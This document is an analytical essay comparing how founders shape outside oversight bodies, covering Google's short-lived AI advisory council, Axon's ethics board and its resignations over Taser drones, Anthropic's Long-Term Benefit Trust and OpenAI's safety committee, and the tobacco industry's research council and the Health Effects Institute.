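Google adopted a set of AI principles in 2018, after thousands of its employees petitioned against its work for the Pentagon. On 26 March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help apply these principles. The council would meet four times that year. It would offer outside perspectives on difficult questions, including facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, according to Exeter College's *Professor Floridi appointed to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019). Google had already chosen the members but left the agenda fairly open. Walker, a senior Google executive, said he wanted to "see what agenda they want to set", as quoted in ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*.

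The eight members were Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician; the computer scientists De Kai and Joanna Bryson; the philosopher Luciano Floridi; William Burns, a former American diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

On 1 April a group of employees published a letter demanding that Google remove James because of her views on transgender people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. Silicon Republic's *Staff protest anti-LGBTQ member of Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that more than 1,000 employees had signed by the next day. Some of those signatories may have been outsiders, since MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) had counted almost a thousand signatures a day earlier, including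 some from academics and people at other companies. Acquisti had already withdrawn, saying the council was not the right forum for him. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, explaining that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted".

Nearly all the recorded objections concerned Google's choice of members. Besides James, critics objected to Gibbens because of her company's connection with military drones. Google had defended James's appointment by citing "diversity of thought", which the letter reproduced by Boing Boing (2019) called a misuse of the language of diversity. The signatories objected to James's record on the rights of people they thought AI was most likely to harm, though there is a case for including conservatives on a council meant to reflect public opinion.

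The letter's request that Google put vulnerable communities "at the centre of decision-making", as published by Gizmodo Australia, went a little further, because the council had no decisions to make. The clearest complaint about the council's lack of power came years later, in Drukarch and Viktorova's *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, which concludes from the episode that companies should be open about how they select members and should give a board real authority. The second lesson is sensible, but lack of authority probably did not cause the collapse, because the council closed before it had given any advice that Google could ignore.

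Google could have met the letter's main demand by removing one person. By closing the council, it avoided choosing between James and her critics, and it no longer had to replace anyone else who left.

### How Axon recruited its critics

Axon makes the Taser, an electric stun weapon used by about 94% of American police agencies, and is the country's largest producer of police body cameras. It set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018 to advise on new products but gave it no power to approve or block them. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) is unusually open about how this worked.

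Axon picked the first members and later added people they suggested. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including former police chiefs, lawyers and technologists. Each received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, so resigning meant giving up at most $15,000 a year. Axon also paid $20,000 towards staffing the board and preparing the report to the Policing Project, a New York University centre directed by board member Barry Friedman.

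Axon also made the board several promises, called operating principles. The most important was to discuss any ethically risky product with the board before launching it. If Axon broke this promise, the board could complain in public or resign, but it could not stop the launch.

The report also shows that most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, some partly because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The records of such bodies rarely include refusals. In April 2018 a coalition of more than 40 groups wrote to the new board to raise concerns, and called live face recognition on body cameras "categorically unethical". The people who joined were therefore more willing than many critics to work with Axon on its terms, though they still disagreed with the company a good deal.

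### The first ruling on face recognition

The board concluded in its 2019 report that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. Members had considered three of the less controversial uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten a licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short local "most wanted" list. They found that high accuracy in ideal conditions was a poor guide to performance on a moving camera in poor light. The software also made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour.

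They asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, which compares a face with a database, and Axon agreed. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) reports that Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, said the technology raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technical limits.

This was a real concession to an advisory board, though Axon gave up little at the time. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were building face matching into a product, and camera batteries could not yet support continuous scanning through a shift. The board had also promised to reconsider if the technology became much more accurate and worked equally well for everyone, whereas the coalition had wanted Axon to rule out live face matching for good.

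### Eight votes to four

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. The board spent more than a year reviewing only the use it found most persuasive, as an alternative to guns. A Taser works at no more than 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A flying Taser might let them keep their distance without killing anyone.

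The members designed a pilot with the safeguards they would want, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a lock that kept the drone from firing until a supervisor approved. In May 2022 they voted eight to four against running even that pilot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives each side's reasons. The four supporters pointed out that American police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were strong enough for a trial in a few cities. The eight opponents accepted that the drone might save lives but doubted that police would follow the rules. The country has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another.

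Less than three weeks later, on 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. A gunman had killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the week before. Axon proposed installing drones in school ceilings, where remote operators could launch them using the school's cameras. The board had never evaluated this use and had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance. Friedman, the board's chair, told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

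Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of those who resigned must have supported a limited trial. The dispute was therefore partly about Axon's failure to consult the board, which members could object to whatever they thought of armed drones.

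Axon paused the project the same day. Smith's statement, quoted in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, called it "unfortunate" that some members had withdrawn, so he knew they were leaving when he issued it. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, along with four days of public criticism. Al-Sibai's *Most of Company's Ethics Board Resigns in Disgust Over Taser-Wielding Drones* instead gives the impression that the pause came first and failed to satisfy the members.

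### What Axon did next

The board disbanded soon afterwards. In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, led by an Axon executive. The council had narrower terms than the old board and would advise on "a limited number of products per year". A year later The Markup could find no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website.

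Axon kept pursuing drones. In 2023 it said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of tactical drones. By April 2025 it was selling Sky-Hero's equipment to American police, according to DroneLife (2025). SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) reported a much larger deal with another drone maker that November. There is no sign that Axon has sold a drone carrying a Taser. The pause may have lasted, or the idea may have proved impractical, as several board members had predicted.

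Another company has since taken a similar idea into schools. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) describes drones from Mithril Defense that schools in three states planned to use from the 2026 school year. Pilots fly them from the company's headquarters in Texas. Axon's board, which advised only Axon, had wanted officers at the scene even in Axon's limited pilot program.

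Face recognition returned in December 2025, when about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people. The officers did not see the matches, which trained reviewers checked later. Smith called it "early-stage field research", not a product launch, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. The trial can be compared with what the board had asked for in 2019:

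| The board's condition | The Edmonton trial |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy, equal across groups | Smith said accuracy had improved significantly, but Axon accepted that lighting, distance and angle could still affect darker-skinned people more |
| Evidence of a benefit before development | The trial was meant to supply evidence about how well the technology worked |
| An open, democratic decision before adoption | The city's police commission raised no objection in September; police and Axon announced the trial in December |

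Axon can fairly argue that it had to test the cameras somewhere to learn whether they now met the first condition. Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was "a great idea" but that this one lacked transparency and accountability, and he asked Axon to publish its evaluations. According to Biometric Update, Alberta's privacy commissioner said she had not approved the trial, and the police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need permission. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), the researcher Kate Robertson called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

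The board's best-known success lasted about six years. Axon kept researching the technology during that time. The board had promised to revisit the question, but it no longer existed when Axon wanted to use the technology.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes a complaint harder to ignore. But the people who care most about quality, and whose complaints would have been most effective, are often the first to leave. One of Hirschman's examples is a bad state school, which loses its most demanding critics when parents move their children elsewhere.

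Axon's departing members made a good case for having stayed as long as they did. They believed they had persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool that gathered data from social media and to hold back on face recognition. They had also seen products Axon was only considering, and could warn legislators about the kinds of technology coming. Yoshino defended staying on Meta's board on similar grounds. Axon's members lost their access when they resigned. In 2019 Axon answered the board's detailed technical questions, but by 2025 Friedman was asking for its test results through a reporter.

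Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. He described American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government, hoping to prevent something worse. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them, and the officials lost the leverage of threatening to resign. Axon had already rejected its board's advice on other occasions. If the members had accepted the school announcement too, the company would have had little reason to take its promise to consult them seriously again.

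The resignations at Axon are not strong evidence that the board members rejected the founder's terms. They wrote that they had all joined "understanding that we are advisory only". They left because Axon had broken one of its own terms, the promise to consult them, and because they concluded that it did not share their values. Acquisti's withdrawal from Google's council is closer to a rejection of the terms, since he left within days of its announcement, before it had done any work.

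A lack of resignations proves even less, partly because of non-disclosure agreements. Axon's former members could publish their reasons for opposing the drone because Axon had already made the project public. If the company had gone ahead with a secret product against their advice, they could have resigned but not explained why.

Resignations can also quickly change a board's balance of opinion. If all eight opponents of the pilot were among the nine who resigned, everyone who remained had voted for it. Access Now's departure from the Partnership on AI removed one critic from a large membership, but Axon lost three quarters of its board in a day. That loss attracted national attention and was followed by a pause, which a single resignation might not have achieved. It also left nobody inside with the standing to object when Axon wrote the rules for the next council.

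Smith apparently defended keeping the board weak, in remarks quoted in *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us*. He argued that if the board could govern the company, Axon would have to add more members sympathetic to the police, which would defeat the purpose of inviting critics. Founders may well be more willing to seat their opponents on a board that cannot bind them. But Axon's critics needed only a guarantee that the company would hear them before it announced a new weapon, which Axon could have given without letting them run the company.

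## Oversight bodies created by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to choose most of its directors, whereas Axon's board could only complain or leave. Noah Feldman, whose memo had proposed a Supreme Court for Facebook, also helped design the trust. Its main drafters, the lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explained the arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

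OpenAI instead gave a committee of its own board the power to delay new models. Two state attorneys general later made that power much harder to take away.

### Why Anthropic wanted a different kind of shareholder

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies the trust's design by pointing to the harm the company could do to people who never deal with it. Unlike customers and suppliers, who can bargain over terms, the general public cannot charge Anthropic for a risk to national security or widespread job losses. The larger these side effects are, the less Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to protect the people they harm.

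Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But shareholders still elect the directors and can remove or sue them, so the directors have little incentive to consider the public. Anthropic therefore created a shareholder with no interest in profit.

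The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who may hold no financial stake in Anthropic. It owns a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. In 2023, when the board had five seats, the trust was to elect one director at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, giving it a majority within four years. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and phased in the trust's power so that it could correct mistakes. It wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate".

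The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders and receive advance notice of certain major actions. They can also request information, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing.

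### Nine trustees in about three years

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, which Morley and colleagues present as a way for trustees to reassess each other often.

| Trustee | Known for | Joined | Left |
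|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND research institute | 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts of interest |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 | April 2024, for the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development | 2023 | Between October 2025 and October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of a charity group | 2023 | Between October 2025 and October 2026 |
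| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026, for a senior post at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Summer 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

Only Shah remains of the five trustees Anthropic picked, and one seat was empty in late October 2026. Several of the original five had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, while their successors came from law, defence policy, central banking and physics. A board that chooses its own members can evidently change its character quickly, at least when terms are short.

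The change may have left the trust with less expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Unlike Christiano, none of the four trustees serving that October had made a career in AI safety research. Christiano now sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer after leaving the trust. He went straight from choosing the company's directors to working for the managers they supervise, which raises a question about independence. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything he did as a trustee. Still, a rule against holding Anthropic stock does not protect against that kind of influence, and a waiting period between the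 two roles would.

### A majority that lasted about a month

The trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. It then elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025 and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026. After it added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026, directors it had chosen held four of the seven seats.

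Kreps resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in late October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. Under the company's charter before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie. The trust lacked a majority only because its trustees had not filled the seat. Candidates may have been wary of joining just before a very large share sale.

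Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not known to have opposed the company, either by removing a director or by publishing an objection. This is weak evidence that the trustees defer to the company, because they advise it in private, the trust makes no public filings, and Anthropic said from the start that it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions. They may have privately changed some of the company's plans, but the public has no more reason to believe this than to doubt it.

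### Who can overrule the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to alter the trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, a route Anthropic calls a "failsafe". The required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power. Yoshino and Lemos object to this override, but it has a reasonable purpose, which is to prevent five people whom no shareholder elected from keeping a badly designed arrangement in place permanently.

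The stronger complaint is that outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, identified the voting thresholds in the company's charter, which was obtained from the state of Delaware in 2024, but maintained the same concerns. By autumn 2026, the amended charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement, or a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Bilanz, still described the trust as opaque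 days before the company filed for its listing.

The trust agreement also limits who can sue the trustees for neglecting the trust's purpose. Anthropic can, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. These provisions don't give members of the public that right, even though the trust exists to protect the wider public.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the law on share sales forced it to disclose more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a new balance of power:

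- The seven co-founders jointly hold one Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the three directors the trust does not elect.
- Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on a few matters.
- The trust keeps its Class T share, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes has no expiry date.

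Anthropic's founders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Their share of the votes protects the trust from outside investors, who can no longer outvote the founders on general matters. It also means that many attempts to change the trust would need the founders' support. If a failsafe still exists and requires 75% of the general votes, nobody could reach that figure without the founders, who would need only about half of the remaining votes.

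The employees' shares matter because of a new check on the trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, says that one of the four directors the trust elects is a "designated" director. If the trust elects that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of the employees. The check covers only this seat, but the seat decides who has the majority, because the founders elect three directors and the trust elects three others. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

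Since the employees' shares did not exist before the listing, this limit on the trust must be new. The trustees presumably accepted it, and none has objected in public. They may have thought it a fair concession in return for a share structure that limits investors' influence. Still, in the first large revision of the trust's terms since 2023, the founders gained votes and the trust lost the power to choose one director freely.

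The balance could later shift toward the trust, because the founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the trust's share continues. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the whole board would be slow.

It is unclear whether the trust could stop a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, had found no explicit requirement for managers to leave that decision to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Liddell and Narasimhan, both chosen by the trust. The trustees can replace directors who handle such a decision badly, but probably only after the model has been released.

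### OpenAI's committee and the power to stop a release

Events at OpenAI had already shown that a board's legal power may have little effect in a crisis. The company's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. Nobody disputed the board's right to fire him, but the directors could not make the decision last because the company's staff were ready to leave with him.

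The new board announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two weeks after the two leaders of OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI resigned. The committee had four directors, including Altman, and five of OpenAI's technical and policy staff, so six of its nine members worked for the company whose safety they were to judge. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

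That September OpenAI turned it into a committee of independent directors. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Altman and the other employees left the committee. OpenAI said that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. This was an improvement, but the board could still withdraw the power it had granted.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, because a charity controlled the business. An earlier plan would have reduced the charity mainly to making grants, but OpenAI dropped it in May 2025 after talks with the two offices. Under the final terms, agreed with both offices in October 2025, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business and can appoint and remove all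 of its directors.

OpenAI's memorandum with California places the Safety and Security Committee within the foundation. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware added that the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

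Delaware also required the committee's chair to stay off the board of the business, and the foundation to have at least two directors who were not on that board within a year. These conditions suggest that OpenAI kept Kolter and Christiano off the business's board in order to comply, since Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, a month before the deadline. Stokel-Walker instead attributes their separate positions to OpenAI's recognition of a conflict of interest. Many of the foundation's other directors still sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," though she thinks the settlement protects the public better than the earlier proposals did.

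The two states mostly kept existing terms in place. The foundation's control dates from OpenAI's early years as a charity, and the committee already had the power to delay models. The states did change the amendment rule, so OpenAI can no longer drop these terms without answering to the attorneys general. No other body in these cases has gained as much from outside its company, but the terms are still not fully independent of OpenAI, which accepted the conditions in return for a restructuring it wanted. The states had leverage because OpenAI held charitable assets. An attorney general would not have similar leverage over Anthropic's trust, because Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the beginning.

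OpenAI's internal safety group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI releases an approved model unless Kolter's committee intervenes. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings were confidential.

### Evaluators inside the companies

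In late 2026 both companies began letting outsiders work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's share filing as a sign that it will host such evaluators whatever its rivals do. OpenAI followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

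A third arrangement comes from the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

| | Who picks the overseer | Scope | What the overseer may publish |
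|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Broad, with access like an employee's | Its own reports; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Whatever each agreement covers | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Probably the internal controls for which minimum standards are due in January 2027 | Unclear |

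Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access is similar, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

The right to publish without a veto is still valuable, because it lets an embedded evaluator tell the public about a problem while it still matters. By contrast, Axon's board members had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and neither Anthropic's trustees nor Kolter's committee regularly publish their advice. OpenAI's right to ask for delays could weaken this benefit, because a warning about a new model is much less useful once millions of people are using it. The effect depends on whether the assessors can refuse a delay and how long one can last.

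The auditors' position is the least certain. The companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors will start without knowing exactly what they must check. A company also has an advantage in any disagreement with its auditor, because it pays the auditor and can replace it. Financial auditing has the same problem, but the law requires financial audits and regulators can punish auditors who do them badly.

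### Which design choices are hardest to undo

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), written before most of these arrangements existed, sets out five choices that a company faces: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. The paper does not rank these choices by how long they last, but the record at Anthropic and OpenAI suggests a rough order.

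| Design choice | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's committee | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal structure | A separate trust that owns a share with no expiry date | Part of a foundation that controls the business, under terms agreed with two states | Hardest |
| Binding decisions | Elects directors, though employees may decide on one seat | Can halt a release | Hard, if written into a charter or an agreement with a state |
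| Responsibilities | Choosing directors and giving advice | Reviewing safety and security | Moderate, since neglect can narrow them without an amendment |
| Resources | A contractual right to information, with exceptions | Depends largely on OpenAI's staff for information | Fairly easy |
| Members | One-year terms; trustees choose successors | Chosen from the foundation's directors | Easiest |

Founders' terms last longest when they are part of the legal structure, because other people acquire rights under it. Anthropic could not cancel the Class T share by itself, and OpenAI could not abandon the terms of its restructuring without risking a lawsuit from a state. However, Anthropic's listing shows that a founder can keep a structure in place and still change its effect by adding other shares.

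Membership is the easiest feature of these bodies to change, and it may matter most in a crisis. A trustee willing to remove a director, or a committee chair willing to stop a profitable model, could fully use powers that neither body has yet used in public. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". One-year terms let the trustees correct a bad choice quickly, but to be reappointed, a trustee who wants to confront the company may need the support of colleagues who would rather avoid conflict.

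## Tobacco research and car-exhaust research: two industry-funded bodies over decades

None of the AI bodies is much more than ten years old, which is too short a time to see how well a founder's terms last after the people who wrote them have retired. Two American research bodies have much longer records. In 1954 cigarette companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research and closed under a legal settlement reached in 1998. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies how air pollution affects health and gets its money from vehicle makers and their regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

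Both bodies spent industry money studying whether the industry's products made people ill. For decades, the council helped the cigarette companies dispute that smoking did, while the institute confirmed evidence that industry groups had challenged.

### A committee designed by a public relations firm

Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and in December 1953 the researcher Ernst Wynder reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice caused tumours. The historian Allan Brandt described the cigarette companies' response in written testimony for the American government, which sued them in 1999.

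The executives first planned a "Tobacco Industry Committee for Public Information". John Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, doubted this would work, because a campaign that merely called the evidence unproven might look self-interested. He advised them to sponsor research and put the word "research" in the committee's name. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* gives a similar account, in which Hill persuaded the companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

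Many researchers had urged the companies to give the money to the American Cancer Society, the National Cancer Institute or the National Research Council, because the public would believe only an independent assessment. The companies decided to run their own programme instead.

The tobacco companies announced the committee in January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that Hill and Knowlton wrote and placed in 448 newspapers. The companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". Timothy Hartnett, the president of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, who became the committee's first chairman, had written more candidly a few weeks earlier that one of the hardest tasks would be "how to handle significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop".

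The founders also controlled the other important posts. Hill and Knowlton executives and industry scientists chose the scientific director together. The executive director, W. T. Hoyt, came from Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific training. A committee of industry lawyers monitored the work from the beginning, paying particular attention to the risk of lawsuits.

### How an open question shaped the grants

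When Hartnett took the chair, the committee told the public that there was "no conclusive scientific proof of a link between smoking and cancer" and that research pointed to many possible causes. This claim gave the committee a reason to spend its grants on basic research into how cancers develop, and Brandt found that it mostly did so. He called the programme distant from the question of whether cigarettes were dangerous, if not completely irrelevant to it.

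The grants could help the companies even if the scientists who took them did nothing dishonest. A careful study of cell growth could be good science without helping to answer the question about cigarettes. It would usually also raise further questions, which the companies could cite as proof that more research was needed. The committee's staff also gave journalists replies to new findings on smoking, typically saying that the findings contained nothing new or were "merely" statistical.

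It is less clear whether the founding claim was false from the start. Brandt testified that scientists had reached a consensus by the mid-1950s. In 1956 a group of experts organised by two health charities and two federal institutes reviewed sixteen studies from five countries and concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer "beyond reasonable doubt". In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler largely accepted the government's case but dated the consensus to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. By her dating, the committee spent its first ten years defending a position that some independent scientists still held.

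The companies had less excuse, because their own scientists were telling them otherwise. In 1953 Claude Teague of R.J. Reynolds reviewed the evidence and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm the link with lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman isolated a powerful carcinogen from the smoke of Camel cigarettes in 1956. By 1959 Rodgman had identified more than thirty related chemicals in smoke, eight of which caused skin cancer in mice. Kessler found that the companies privately recognised the growing evidence while publicly denying it. Even by her later date for when the scientific question was settled, the council continued for another 34 years.

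### The advisory board and the special projects

The committee's Scientific Advisory Board, made up of researchers from universities and hospitals, reviewed applications and recommended grants. Its first chairman was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist and former head of the country's main cancer charity, who also became the committee's scientific director. Little believed that heredity played a large part in who got cancer. He probably needed no instructions to doubt the case against cigarettes, so he seems to have agreed with the founders' terms from the start.

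According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, sugar companies set up a foundation in 1943 to pay for research that supported their position. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director. If the way an organisation is founded has a lasting effect on it, some of that effect on the tobacco committee came from the sugar industry.

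From the 1960s the council also funded "special projects", which did not have to go through the advisory board. Before the trial, the Department of Justice (2003) argued that lawyers recommended research, the cigarette companies approved it and the lawyers then administered the projects. Kessler discussed the special projects in a part of her ruling on joint research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers, alongside their efforts to develop expert witnesses. She wrote that the industry's lawyers in general "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake", and that they vetted scientific papers to protect the companies, as quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*.

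The two channels explain how respectable scientists could serve on the board while the council did what its founders wanted. An independent committee protects only the work that has to pass through it. The board's members could judge every application on its merits, and their reputations helped the whole council, but they had no say over projects that lawyers had chosen as useful in court.

Of the three explanations for why a founder's terms last, continuing control best fits the special projects, because someone had to choose and approve each one. The ordinary grants might have continued without that control. Researchers who received money for basic science had good reason to want more, and a board that had always funded such work would probably have kept funding it even if the companies had lost interest.

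The council remained under its founders' terms until it closed, and nobody outside the industry ever gained control of its agenda or money. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* explains that the 1998 settlement ordered the closure of the council and two other industry bodies, and that Kessler's ruling later barred the companies from re-creating them in form or function. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009, but did not uphold liability for the council itself, which no longer existed (Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009)).

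### An institute with two kinds of funder

The EPA and car makers created the Health Effects Institute because they distrusted each other's research on vehicle exhaust. The EPA needed to know how dangerous the exhaust was, and car makers did not want to pay for expensive changes based on studies they distrusted. They agreed to fund a separate institute, usually in equal shares, and to let neither side run it.

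A board of directors with no ties to the sponsors oversees the institute. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the law professor who had been the Watergate special prosecutor. In 2025 the chairman was Richard Meserve, who once led the federal agency that regulates nuclear power. The work itself goes through several steps, which HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, sets out in its record of the EPA's latest award:

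1. The institute draws up a research plan every five years after consulting the EPA, its industry sponsors and others.
2. It publishes a call for proposals, and outside experts review the applications.
3. A research committee selects the studies and oversees them, and the board gives final approval after checking how the committee made its choice.
4. A review committee examines the finished work and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
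5. The institute publishes a report on every study it has funded, together with the commentary.

The separation between the two committees matters because people who have chosen a study and overseen it for years may judge its results too leniently. All 20 people on the two committees in 2025 were academics, and none served on both, according to the membership lists in the Health Effects Institute's 2025 annual report. The publication rule is just as important, because sponsors learn which questions the institute will study before anyone knows the answers and cannot stop it from publishing results they dislike.

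The sponsors have some influence, because the institute consults them on its five-year plan. A car maker could, for example, argue for more research on tyre dust and less on diesel engines. But it cannot pick the researchers, and the EPA can argue for the opposite.

### Reanalysing the fine-particle studies

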